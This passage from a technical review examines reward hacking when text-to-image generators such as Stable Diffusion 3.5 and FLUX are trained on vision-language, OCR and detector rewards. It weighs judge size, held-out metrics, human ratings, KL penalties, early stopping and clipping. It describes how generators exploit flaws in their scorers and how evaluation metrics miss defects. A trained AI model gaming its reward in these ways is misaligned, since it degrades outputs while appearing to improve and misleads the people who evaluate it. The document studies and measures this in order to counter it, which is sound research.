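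### Are larger judges harder to exploit?

If the faults lie in the judge, a more capable judge should help. Wu and colleagues at ByteDance tested this with five versions of their judge, from 1 billion to 26 billion parameters. They used them to train FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0. Human evaluators then checked whether images for 240 prompts showed the key elements each prompt described. The table gives these alignment scores out of 100 and each judge's accuracy at picking the image people preferred in unfamiliar pairs.

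| Size of judge | Accuracy on unfamiliar pairs | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

This is some of the best evidence that a VLM reward can produce real improvements in prompt alignment, because people checked the results. A larger judge clearly helped Seedream. FLUX.1-dev got most of its gain with the 2-billion-parameter judge, and moving to 26 billion added only 1.2 points.

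Seedream's score also improved without a larger judge. It rose from 81.6 to 83.6 when Wu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter judge to explain its decisions in words. The score also depended on the quality of the reference images. Comparing new images with the best two of 16 earlier attempts gave 83.6, while comparing them with the worst two gave 80.6.

Wu and colleagues go further and claim that large judges resist reward hacking. Their evidence is that, late in training, the variation in reward from image to image had almost disappeared with the 1-billion- and 2-billion-parameter judges but stayed large with the 26-billion-parameter judge. They interpret low variation as a sign that the generator has settled on a few uniform, high-scoring images, and high variation as a sign that it is still producing diverse ones.

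But the variation in reward depends on the judge as well as the images. Suppose two generators produce equally varied pictures. A small judge might give "yes" a probability of 0.99 for every picture, while a large judge might give lower scores for errors such as a missing dog or a wrong colour, so that its scores range from 0.5 to 0.95. The large judge's reward varies more, although the pictures are no more diverse. Its scores may also leave more room for improvement, which is useful in training but does not necessarily make the reward hard to exploit.

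The human scores record only whether the requested elements are present, so a model could do well on them while its pictures became dark, repetitive or malformed. A stronger test would take the final images from all five runs, measure their diversity with the same tool and have people rate their quality.

Unlike DDPO and Flow-GRPO, the ReFL method that Wu and colleagues used passes the judge's gradient back into the generator. Hong and colleagues mention a hypothesis from earlier work that such methods are more prone to reward hacking than methods that use only the score. If that is right, a judge that resists reward hacking under ReFL should resist it at least as well under Flow-GRPO, but the RewardDance experiments did not test this.

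A judge's size alone is not enough in at least one related task, image editing. *EditScore* (2025) reports an experiment in which several judges gave the reward for training OmniGen2. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general model almost three times as large as the biggest RewardDance judge, failed to give useful guidance without fine-tuning for the task, and training became unstable. The judge was too unreliable to learn from, which is a different problem from a generator learning to exploit its judge. Still, the result suggests that training a judge for the task can matter more than its number of parameters.

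## How can reward hacking be told from improvement?

The reward rises whether a generator is drawing better pictures or exploiting an error in the scoring, so developers can't tell which is happening from the training curve. The usual test is to score the trained model's images with metrics that weren't used in training, on prompts from a different source. Liu and colleagues tested Flow-GRPO this way on the general prompts of DrawBench. If the reward rises while these held-out metrics fall, the images have probably become worse in some way. If the metrics stay level, the images may still have become worse in ways the metrics don't measure.

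### What the held-out metrics measure

Most studies choose from the same short list of metrics.

| Metric | Underlying model | Input | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | CLIP | prompt and image | which image a user would choose |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | prompt and image | which image people would prefer |
| ImageReward | BLIP, which also links images with text | prompt and image | how experts would rank images for prompt match and quality |
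| Aesthetic Score | CLIP | image only | how attractive people would find the image |
| DeQA | a vision-language model | image only | low-level quality, such as sharpness |
| UnifiedReward | a vision-language model | prompt and image | prompt match, coherence and style |

PickScore learned from the choices of users of text-to-image systems, and ImageReward learned from comparisons by expert annotators, according to *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026).

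A held-out metric is useful only if it doesn't share the reward's faults. PickScore and HPSv2 are both based on CLIP and trained on human preferences, and Mao and colleagues report that both give higher scores to oversaturated images. If developers train on PickScore and check the result with HPSv2, oversaturation can raise both scores. When Mao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore, its PickScore rose from 21.70 to 22.82, but human raters thought the image quality had dropped.

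Metrics can overlap even when their designs differ. When Hong and colleagues trained the larger Janus-Pro model with Grounding DINO as the reward, the ORM score also rose, although Grounding DINO is an object detector and ORM is a vision-language model. Both scores depend on whether the requested objects are recognisable. Conversely, training on HPS did not consistently raise PickScore, although both are based on CLIP. Developers therefore have to measure the overlap rather than infer it from the metrics' designs.

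The usual test is more informative for alignment rewards based on OCR or a detector than for PickScore, because they have less in common with the preference metrics. There is still some overlap, since GenEval also uses CLIP to check colours.

Mao and colleagues also check for hacking without a second metric. They score high-quality reference images with the reward model and suspect hacking once the generator's images score higher on average. But a generator could also outscore the references by improving. In their runs, the generated images outscored the references throughout training, so this check can't show when hacking begins.

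### Pairs of clean and flawed images

Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs of clean and malformed images test the metrics directly, because both images in a pair share the same prompt. A metric earns one point for scoring the clean image higher, half a point for a tie and nothing for scoring the malformed image higher. Guessing would average 0.50.

| Metric | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Average |
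|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |

With 202 pairs and no ties, random guessing would score between 0.43 and 0.57 about 95% of the time. The results for DeQA and HPS are consistent with guessing. Aesthetic Score did slightly worse than guessing, so it may even favour some defects.

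The averages don't distinguish metrics that miss a defect from metrics that reward it. UnifiedReward gave the two images different scores in 110 pairs, and the clean image scored higher in 86 of them. Grounding DINO did equally well on the 59 pairs where its scores differed. These two metrics mostly miss defects rather than reward them. HPS always gives the two images different scores, but it often scores the flawed one higher. In a pair showing rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair, it gave 0.329 to the clean image and 0.336 to the flawed one, while Grounding DINO and ORM each gave both images the same score.

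Liu and colleagues based their claim of "very little reward hacking" on held-out scores that included DeQA, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. If training had made duplicated limbs more common, DeQA might not have fallen, and Aesthetic Score could have risen. Only ImageReward was clearly better than chance at ranking the flawed image lower, and it still got 62 pairs wrong. Stable scores on these metrics are therefore weak evidence that structural defects are absent.

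They are not evidence that the defects are present, either. Hong and colleagues assembled only a few pairs, for a study of Janus-Pro, whose typical defects may differ from those of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A metric that is unreliable on single pairs can still show a weak tendency when averaged over thousands of images. The same metrics also fell sharply when Liu and colleagues trained on GenEval without the KL penalty, so they do respond to other kinds of damage.

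### Folding quality into one number

Wang and colleagues, who developed GDRO, wanted a single score that would go down when a model gained reward at the expense of quality. Their corrected score is

r_corrected = r(û − 3) + 0.2

where r is the trained score and û is the average of UnifiedReward's ratings for prompt match, coherence and style. For models trained on GenEval they leave out the rating for prompt match, because it kept rising as the pictures lost detail. Adding 0.2 only makes the charts easier to draw. They subtract 3 because û mostly falls between 3 and 4.

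That choice affects which model wins. UnifiedReward's scale starts at 1, so subtracting 1 would be at least as natural. The table shows the OCR results under both choices, recalculated from the published ratings.

| Model | OCR score | û | Subtracting 3 | Subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | 0.584 | 3.426 | 0.449 | 1.617 |
| GDRO | 0.872 | 3.419 | 0.565 | 2.309 |
| Flow-GRPO, earlier in training | 0.871 | 3.400 | 0.548 | 2.291 |
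| Flow-GRPO, later in training | 0.954 | 3.295 | 0.481 | 2.389 |

Subtracting 3 puts GDRO first and the later Flow-GRPO model barely above the original. Subtracting 1 puts the later Flow-GRPO model first. It overtakes the earlier one with any constant below about 2.19, and GDRO with any constant below about 1.97. (Wang and colleagues print 0.570 for GDRO, slightly more than their ratings give, but the order is the same.)

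The constant sets how much quality a gain in text accuracy is worth. At an OCR score of 0.87 and a û of 3.4, if we subtract 3, a loss of 0.1 in û cancels an OCR gain of about 0.22. If we subtract 1, the same loss cancels a gain of only 0.04. The formula also fails for very poor images, because if û drops below 3, a model with better text gets a lower corrected score.

In the human study of these models, the later Flow-GRPO model got fewer votes for quality than the earlier one, which supports the direction of the correction but not any particular constant. The score also has UnifiedReward's weaknesses, such as its 92 ties on the artifact pairs and its high ratings for the dark FLUX pictures. Wang and colleagues themselves say that the score cannot measure the degree of hacking precisely. Reporting the OCR score and the quality ratings side by side would give readers more information without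 requiring a constant.

Other combined scores can also hide a loss on one measure behind a gain on another. Researchers sometimes average several held-out metrics into a "gold" score that stands in for the true objective, and the experiments on GRPO-Guard, a modified clipping rule, plot such a score against the reward. The WISE benchmark calculates its overall score as 0.7 × consistency + 0.2 × realism + 0.1 × aesthetics. When Hong and colleagues trained the larger Janus-Pro with Grounding DINO as the reward, this score rose only from 0.4685 to 0.4689, because a small gain in consistency offset the loss of realism. With equal weights, it would have fallen from 0.511 to 0.502.

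### Asking a second judge

Another approach is to have a different model judge whether the images match their prompts. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) tested how well this works on 398 new prompts in GenEval's style. For each prompt, the test compared the best of 16 images from the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, chosen by a vision-language model, with one image from the version that Liu and colleagues had trained on GenEval with a KL penalty. People and two automatic judges each judged all 796 images. One automatic judge applied GenEval's rules to the output of a different object detector, OWLv2. The other, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, answered separate questions about each part of the prompt.

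| Judge | Original model, best of 16, judged correct | Trained model, one image, judged correct | Correct images passed (original / trained) | Wrong images passed (original / trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | | |
| Detector | 59.5% | 70.4% | 78.9% / 89.7% | 13.6% / 9.4% |
| Vision-language model | 77.1% | 76.6% | 95.0% / 95.0% | 34.7% / 18.8% |

The last two columns treat the human verdicts as correct. The trained model's lead was about twice as large under the detector judge as under human judgment, mainly because the detector judge rejected more of the original model's correct images than of the trained model's. The official GenEval code and the training reward have the same bias. On prompts with objects that GenEval's detector can recognize, they passed 56–70% of the correct images from the original model and 81–86% of those from the trained one.

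So part of a rise in the GenEval score can come from images becoming easier for the detector to judge correctly. Suppose a generator followed 70% of its prompts both before and after training. If the detector's error rates changed as in the table, the generator's score would still rise from 59% to 66%. The effect on ordinary images may differ, because a vision-language model selected the original model's images in this experiment.

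Most of the bias concerns colours. The share of correct images that the detector judge passed differed between the two models by about 21 points on prompts with colours and 5 points on the others. On prompts with three coloured objects, the trained model led by 21 points when scored by the two automatic judges together, but by about 7 when scored by people. The detector judge and the training reward use the same CLIP colour classifier, but this doesn't explain the bias, which remained when Bhatnagar substituted a colour classifier trained elsewhere. Larger, more visible objects can't explain it either, since the trained model's objects filled 17% of the picture on average, compared with 30% for the original model's.

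The vision-language judge erred in the other direction, passing about a third of the original model's wrong images, which eliminated the trained model's lead. Another vision-language model had already chosen these images as the best of 16, so the wrong ones tended to contain mistakes that such models overlook. The model that chose the images and the judge came from different families, although both contain a language model from the Qwen3 series. Two more judges, one from another family and one four times as large, passed the wrong images in the same way.

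Bhatnagar studied selection, but the finding also matters for training, because a generator trained on a vision-language model's scores learns to make images that score highly, including images with mistakes the model misses. A second vision-language model may well miss the same mistakes, even if another company made it. A detector and a vision-language model tend to fail in different ways, so a large disagreement between them, as here, is a good reason to have people look at the images.

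### What human raters found

The human verdicts also show that the improvement in position is mostly real, which the pass@k experiments left open because no person had checked the detector's verdicts. On the 79 prompts that asked for a position, the share of images people judged correct was 37 points higher for the trained model's single image than for the original model's best of 16, and 39 points higher in a repeat with new images. A person also looked through up to eight of the original model's images for each position prompt and found a correct one for 52% of the prompts, while the trained model's single image was correct for 92%.

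On the other 319 prompts, people judged the trained model no better than the best of 16 samples. This fits the earlier finding that training mainly made the model more reliable on these skills.

Three people, none of them the author, did all the labelling, and two of them agreed on 98 of the 100 images they both labelled. Their instructions resembled GenEval's rule in one respect. "A right of B" meant that A had to be beside B, and neither object could be in front of or inside the other. A dog wearing the tie would fail under either rule, so people with looser instructions might see a smaller improvement. The labellers judged only whether each image matched its prompt, not its quality.

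Several other studies have had people judge generators trained on alignment rewards. *RubricRL* (2025) used a vision-language model to grade each image against a list of criteria written for its prompt. On 1,000 pairs of prompts and criteria, the grader matched human judgments 94.8% of the time. In a separate study with 100 prompts, users picked the best image from models trained with different rewards. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) used an OCR reward and collected separate ratings of text accuracy and visual quality, which is a good design, but the only annotator was one of the paper's authors. The table lists the larger studies.

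| Study | Training reward | Human raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatnagar | GenEval | 3 people, 398 prompts | better prompt match than the original's best of 16, because of position prompts |
| Wang and colleagues (GDRO) | OCR | 21 people, 20 sets of images | little visible gain in text accuracy late in training, with fewer votes for quality |
| Mao and colleagues | OCR | 12 experts, 100 prompts | worse aesthetics and quality than the original |
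| Wu and colleagues (RewardDance) | vision-language judges | 240 prompts | better prompt match, especially with the largest judge |
| *RubricRL* | vision-language grader | 100 prompts | chosen most often among models trained with different rewards |

The favorable results in this table come from studies that asked about prompt match, and the unfavorable ones come from studies that asked about quality. The studies also used different rewards, so the table can't show that OCR rewards do more damage than the others. None of them had people rate the picture quality of a generator trained on GenEval, the evidence most needed to test Liu and colleagues' claim. The *RubricRL* vote mixes prompt match with quality, and beating other trained models does not prove an improvement over the original.

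It is unclear how many judgments Mao and colleagues collected from raters. Their main text reports 12,000 over ten comparisons, but their appendix describes three raters per question and 300 judgments. The discrepancy matters little for their largest effect, because raters preferred the aesthetics of Mao and colleagues' method to those of OCR-trained Flow-GRPO 85.3% of the time, a margin too wide to be chance with 100 prompts.

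### Looking across seeds

People who see one image per prompt can't tell that every seed gives nearly the same picture. Detecting this requires a measure of variety across seeds, such as the DINOv2 distance that Zhang and Liu used. Bhatnagar found a similar loss of variety on a different set of prompts. For the original model, 32 images of one prompt amounted to about 4.3 clearly different pictures, compared with 3.1 for the trained model. Here too, correct images became more alike.

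A measure of variety does not show whether any single picture is good, since eight malformed dogs can differ from each other as much as eight well-drawn ones. But it can detect a change that is invisible in single images. Bhatnagar showed one of the labellers 48 images, half from each model, and asked which model had made each. The labeller identified 20 correctly, no better than chance.

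## What does the KL penalty prevent, and what does it cost?

Liu and colleagues trained one version of a model with a KL penalty and another without, and both reach the same GenEval score. In Bhatnagar's test, a labeller could not tell images made by the version with the penalty from the original model's. The version without it makes pale images that are easy to recognise, so the penalty keeps the images looking like the original model's. It is less clear whether developers need the penalty for this or could get the same result by stopping training sooner.

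### Measuring the distance from the original model

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For the trained policy π_θ and the reference model π_ref, it is

D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = E[ log π_θ(x) − log π_ref(x) ]

where E is an average over outcomes x that the trained policy produces. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

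For a single denoising step, this average has a simple form. Both models receive the same noisy image, predict a mean for the next one (μ_θ or μ_ref) and add Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, σₜ√|Δt|. Their distributions have the same width and differ only in their centres. Each log-probability is a constant minus the squared distance from the mean divided by 2σₜ²|Δt|. The constants cancel in the subtraction, and the random noise averages out. What remains is

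D_KL = ‖μ_θ − μ_ref‖² / (2σₜ²|Δt|)

In Flow-GRPO's sampler, the velocity enters the mean in two places: directly, and through the term that subtracts a little extra noise. If the models' velocities differ by v_θ − v_ref, their means differ by |Δt|(1 + σₜ²(1 − t)/2t) times that amount. Substituting this gives the formula that Liu and colleagues use:

D_KL = (|Δt|/2) · ( 1/σₜ + σₜ(1 − t)/(2t) )² · ‖v_θ − v_ref‖²

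Computing the KL penalty requires running the original network as well as the trained one at every step. With LoRA, this doesn't require a second copy of the model, because switching off the added matrices restores the original.

The penalty grows with the square of the difference, so it is almost zero for small departures and quadruples when a departure doubles. It doesn't depend on whether the departure is an improvement. Moving the dog to the right of the tie incurs the same penalty as blurring its fur, if both change the velocity by the same amount at the same step. But only moving the dog earns reward, which can outweigh the penalty. The penalty should therefore reverse accidental changes, but it can only weaken those that also raise the score, such as a plain background that helps the detector.

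The penalty acts only on images made during training. In the objective as written, if all 24 images of a prompt score the same, every advantage is zero and only the penalty remains, which would pull the model back towards the original. But Zhang and Liu report that the Flow-GRPO pipeline they used drops images with zero advantage before the update. In that pipeline, the penalty has no direct effect on prompts that the model always gets right. It can protect those prompts, and prompts unlike the training set, only through the shared weights.

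### A penalty that grows towards the end

When we substitute Flow-GRPO's noise setting, σₜ = a√(t / (1 − t)), both terms in the bracket become multiples of √((1 − t)/t). The penalty simplifies to

D_KL = (|Δt|/2) · (1/a + a/2)² · (1 − t)/t · ‖v_θ − v_ref‖²

The table gives the weights for a = 0.7 and ten equal steps. The third column applies to a difference in velocity, and the last applies to a difference in the finished picture the network predicts at that step, xₜ − t v. Changing the velocity changes this prediction by t times as much, so late in the process, when t is small, a given change to the picture requires a larger change in velocity.

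| t | (1 − t)/t | Weight on squared difference in velocity | Weight on squared difference in predicted picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.068 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.158 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 2.33 | 0.369 | 4.1 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.42 | 142 |

These weights are calculated from the published formula, not measured in a training run. A schedule with unequal steps would change them because |Δt| would vary, but the factor (1 − t)/t is the same under any schedule. A program has to treat the first step separately because σₜ is infinite at t = 1.

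The KL penalty on a given difference in velocity is 81 times as large at t = 0.1, near the end of generation, as at t = 0.9. A generator largely settles the layout while the image is still mostly noise and adds fine detail near the end, so the penalty probably limits changes to detail more than changes to layout. The reward's influence on the velocity also grows towards the end, but only in proportion to the square root of (1 − t)/t, so it is 9 times as strong at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9. If the noise at both steps affected the reward equally, training could sustain a change in velocity 9 times as large at t = 0.9 as at t = 0.1.

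The results fit this inference but do not test it. The version trained with the penalty learned new layouts and kept nearly all of its measured low-level quality. But a detector rewards layout and mostly ignores sharpness, so a penalty weighted equally at every step might have done the same. Training one model with each kind of penalty would show whether the weighting matters.

The formula also shows why β is hard to interpret without the sampler's settings. Reducing the noise setting a from 0.7 to 0.1 raises the factor (1/a + a/2)² from 3.2 to 101, which makes the same β about 32 times as strong.

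### The same rewards with and without the penalty

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, each with and without the KL penalty, then scored the models' images for DrawBench prompts. The third reward, PickScore, is a preference score and only partly measures prompt alignment. The second column gives each model's result on its training task, and the other columns give the DrawBench scores.

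| Model | Task score | Aesthetic Score | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | see below | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| GenEval, penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
| Text, penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
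| PickScore, no penalty | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |
| PickScore, penalty | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |

The original model's task scores were 0.63 on GenEval, 0.59 on text and 21.72 on PickScore.

GenEval training without the penalty did the most damage, lowering DeQA by 1.30 and ImageReward by about half. With the penalty, DeQA fell by only 0.06, while ImageReward and UnifiedReward ended above the original model's level. The final GenEval score was the same with and without the penalty. The penalty was less effective at protecting Aesthetic Score, which still fell by 0.14, about 30% of its fall without the penalty.

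Text training followed the same pattern, but the damage without the penalty was milder, and DeQA fell by 0.41. The text prompts describe more of the scene than GenEval's do, which may have limited the damage. The text model trained without the penalty may also have stayed closer to the original model. The published scores are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

With PickScore as the reward, every quality score rose with or without the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues think this is because PickScore overlaps with those metrics. But the penalty kept the pictures varied. Without it, they converged on one style, and different seeds gave nearly identical results. Only example images show this collapse. None of the scores in the table reflect it, and Aesthetic Score was even higher for the collapsed model.

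The table cannot show whether the penalty prevents malformed objects, because DeQA and Aesthetic Score did no better than guessing on the pairs of clean and flawed images. The table also gives only one figure for each model, without repeated training runs to show how much the results vary by chance.

Liu and colleagues set the KL penalty's weight, β, to 0.04 for GenEval and text rendering and to 0.01 for PickScore. They tuned β to keep the KL divergence small and nearly constant during training. They compared these settings only with no penalty, so their results don't show how quality changes as β rises or whether a much weaker penalty would have been enough.

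### Why variety can still fall

Even with the KL penalty, images generated from the same GenEval prompt became about a third less varied. The definition of KL divergence may explain why.

The expected divergences of all the steps add up to the divergence between whole denoising runs, which is never smaller than the divergence between the finished images. Suppose the original model draws eight layouts for a prompt, each equally often. If the trained model always draws the same one of the eight, and draws it in the same way as before, the divergence between the images is ln 8, or about 2.1. If it always draws a layout that the original produces once in a thousand attempts, the divergence is ln 1000, or about 6.9.

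The KL divergence is an average over the images that the trained model makes, so it is large when the model makes images that the original almost never made. The penalty is therefore much smaller when the model repeats one of eight familiar layouts and drops the other seven than when it draws an unfamiliar one.

This does not contradict the PickScore result. Collapsing onto one picture still incurs a KL penalty, and with a large enough β that penalty can exceed the gain in reward. But a penalty strong enough to prevent a collapse into one style may still allow much repetition.

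### The price in training time and rare successes

The KL penalty slows training. Liu and colleagues say that a penalised model can reach the same high reward as an unpenalised one but takes longer, with the delay appearing early in training. Wang and Yu found the slowdown serious enough to leave the penalty out of most of their experiments.

A second drawback does not show up in the averages. Zhang and Liu grouped the GenEval prompts by how often the original model had solved them in 32 attempts and measured both trained versions on each group. The table covers the five skills other than position and uses their strict rule.

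| Correct images out of 32 before training | Number of prompts | Success rate after training with penalty | Success rate after training without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 1–2 | 15 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| 3–8 | 56 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 9–16 | 91 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 17–32 | 275 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The penalty made little difference on prompts that the original model often solved, but the version trained without it did much better on the 31 prompts that the original model solved at most twice. The formula predicts this, since the original model almost never made a correct image for those prompts. The gain on them adds about 1.6 percentage points to the overall score, but changes on other prompts cancel about half of it.

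The purple bear is among these prompts, and its success depends on whether a toy counts as a bear. Other cases are clearer improvements. For "a white handbag and a purple bed", 27 of 32 images passed without the penalty and 6 passed with it. For "an orange handbag and a green carrot", the counts were 25 and 2. The pattern has exceptions, such as "a red skis and a brown tie", where no images passed without the penalty and 14 passed with it.

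The groups of rarely solved prompts are small, but the contrast also appears under GenEval's more lenient official rule. Eight prompts outside the position category had no successes under that rule before training. After training, their success rate was 0.14 with the penalty and 0.52 without it.

This drawback does not appear on position prompts. After training, the success rate on the 31 position prompts that the original model never solved in 32 attempts was 0.93 with the penalty and 0.92 without it. This fits Zhang and Liu's idea that a correction learned on one prompt carries over to others that fail for the same reason.

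The weighting of the penalty across steps may also contribute. If the generator determines an object's position in the early steps, where the penalty for departing from the reference model is smallest, position would be easier to correct than other faults under the same β. But position prompts were also by far the most common in training, so the result could have arisen even with an evenly weighted penalty.

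### Could developers stop early instead?

The KL penalty may only delay the model's departure from the original, in which case developers could save computation by training without it and stopping sooner. Black and colleagues raised this possibility in the DDPO paper, citing a study of reward hacking in language models in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton suggested that a KL penalty may be equivalent in practice to early stopping. Black and colleagues therefore used no penalty and chose each model's last good version by eye.

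Liu and colleagues disagree that the penalty is equivalent to early stopping. They compared learning curves with and without the penalty for all three rewards, and report that the penalised model reaches the same high reward as the unpenalised one while keeping its image quality.

The KL penalty seems to do more than delay the loss of image quality. At a GenEval score of 0.95, the model trained with the penalty has a DeQA score of 4.01 in the table, while the model trained without it has 2.77. Comparing them at the same reward is fair because, if the penalty only delayed the damage, both models would have lost the same amount of quality by that point.

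However, Liu and colleagues do not state when in training they measured the unrestrained model. If training continued for many updates after the score reached 0.95, some of the damage could have come after the score stopped rising, and an earlier version might have had the same score with better pictures. If they measured the model when it first reached 0.95, stopping sooner would have meant accepting a lower score.

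Researchers could settle the question by saving versions of both runs at GenEval scores of, say, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, then comparing held-out metrics, variety across seeds and human ratings of quality at each score. If the two runs matched throughout, the penalty would be a slow form of early stopping. If the penalised run was consistently better, the penalty would be doing more than that. Researchers would need several training runs of each kind, because two runs can differ by chance.

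A KL penalty may have some advantage over stopping early, which halts useful and harmful changes together. With the penalty, training can continue to improve the dog's position while the penalty pulls accidental changes, such as blurred fur, back towards the original. The advantage would be smaller for harmful changes that earn reward. For example, a plain background that helps the detector would persist under either approach, though a strong penalty could limit it.

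Evidence from FLUX.1-dev suggests that early stopping can sacrifice text accuracy without fully preserving image quality. In the GDRO experiments, the Flow-GRPO model was already losing to the original model in votes on quality when its OCR score was 0.87, well before it reached 0.95. Stopping at 0.87 would have avoided only part of the quality loss. The comparison is indirect because it is unclear whether those runs used a KL penalty, and the result may not carry over to GenEval.

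A test using the released models would take less compute. Zhang and Liu took the version trained with the penalty and multiplied its LoRA changes by a number λ between 0 and 1 to get models partway between the original and the trained one. The table shows the results on position prompts.

| λ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with one image | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
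| At least one success in 16 images | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At half strength, the model can draw nearly every requested arrangement within 16 attempts, but it succeeds on the first attempt only 59% of the time. The version trained without the KL penalty could be scaled the same way, with image quality measured at each strength. If some intermediate strength gave both a high GenEval score and good images, much of the damage to image quality would be avoidable without a penalty. Failing to find such a strength would be harder to interpret, because training may not move the weights in a straight line, and an early checkpoint could be better than any of the scaled versions.

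### Experiments that left the penalty out

The earliest disagreement over whether the penalty is necessary involved DPOK, which Fan and colleagues developed at about the same time as DDPO. They studied KL penalties and mostly trained a separate diffusion model for each prompt. Black and colleagues compared DPOK's published results with their own four-prompt DDPO run on ImageReward, in which the prompt about wolves showed signs of over-training. DDPO used no penalty, yet after 20,000 scored images all its scores were better than DPOK's on both ImageReward and Aesthetic Score.

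This comparison shows that a model can improve without a KL penalty, at least in a short run, but it doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. DDPO trained one model on all four prompts and kept most of its own settings, so any of these differences could account for its lead. The comparison also stops shortly before the over-training appeared.

Wan and colleagues report longer gains, with no evident reward hacking in their other metrics as FUDOKI's GenEval score rose. They also plot such metrics on DrawBench prompts for models trained on GenEval or PickScore without a KL penalty.

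FUDOKI may be less exposed to some kinds of damage because it works with discrete tokens, whereas a continuous flow model can shift every part of an image by any small amount, but this is a conjecture. FUDOKI also started out weak without guidance, so a general improvement in its images could have hidden smaller losses in the average scores.

Wang and Yu, by contrast, used the KL penalty for GenEval because they found that leaving it out caused performance to degrade significantly or collapse, both with Flow-GRPO's sampler and with their own. The table shows their published scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

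| Sampler | Penalty | GenEval overall | Position | Attribute binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | no | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Flow-GRPO | yes | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Wang and Yu's | no | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Wang and Yu's | yes | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Here the KL penalty raised the trained score itself, most of all on attribute binding. So the penalty does not always lower the reward to preserve quality. It can lead to a higher final reward by keeping the model from drifting into a state where training breaks down. The scores without the penalty are too high for a collapsed model, so they were probably measured before the worst of the decline. Wang and Yu published no held-out quality scores for these models, so their results don't show how much the penalty preserved image quality.

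After tuning, they chose β = 0.001 for their own sampler, a fortieth of the value in the original Flow-GRPO experiments. Their penalty was not necessarily 40 times weaker, because they also changed how the mean depends on the velocity and removed the division by 2σₜ² from the log-probability. Their printed objective omits the KL term, so its exact scale is unclear.

Wang and Yu trained on text and preference rewards without the KL penalty and reached high scores, but they concede that a higher score did not necessarily mean a better picture. Models trained on PickScore and HPSv2 often produced images with too much detail, which Wang and Yu describe as a way to "hack" the reward model.

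The case for a KL penalty is therefore strongest for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on GenEval, where two groups (Liu and colleagues, and Wang and Yu) saw clear harm without one. One group saw the harm in picture quality and the other in the GenEval score, but both used the same base code, so a quirk of that code could have affected both results.

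## What else holds reward hacking back?

The KL penalty discourages every departure from the original model, including useful ones, and it slows training. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to prevent reward hacking. Some methods limit the model's updates so that it can't move too far towards images that score well for the wrong reasons. Others correct the reward so that damaged images no longer score well.

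### Clipping that works at every step

Flow-GRPO already limits each update by clipping. Once a step from a well-rewarded image has become more probable by the margin η, it should stop contributing to the update. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that this limit hardly works in flow models.

Suppose an update moves the mean of a step by Δμ, and let s = σₜ√|Δt| be the size of the noise that the sampler adds. The formula for a step's probability then gives

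log ρₜ = (Δμ · ε) / s − ‖Δμ‖² / (2s²)

The part that contains the noise ε is positive as often as it is negative, but the other part is always negative and pulls the ratio ρₜ below 1. Over the many numbers in an image, the negative contributions add up while the random ones partly cancel. If the mean shifts by a fiftieth of the noise's standard deviation in each number, 54% of the ratios fall below 1 when the image has 100 numbers, and 84% when it has 10,000.

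A well-rewarded step is clipped only when the ratio rises above 1 + η, which now seldom happens, while a poorly rewarded step is clipped when the ratio falls below 1 − η, which happens much more easily. Clipping therefore restrains the push away from low-scoring images more than the push towards high-scoring ones, some of which scored well only because of a flaw in the reward. The random part also grows as s shrinks, so a single margin is too wide for the early, noisy steps and too narrow for the late ones.

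The negative bias also occurs in language models, because its average is minus the KL divergence between the old and new models' steps. Counts of clipped steps are better evidence. In Flow-GRPO, Wang and colleagues found no steps above the upper limit and many below the lower limit, all of them at the end of the denoising process.

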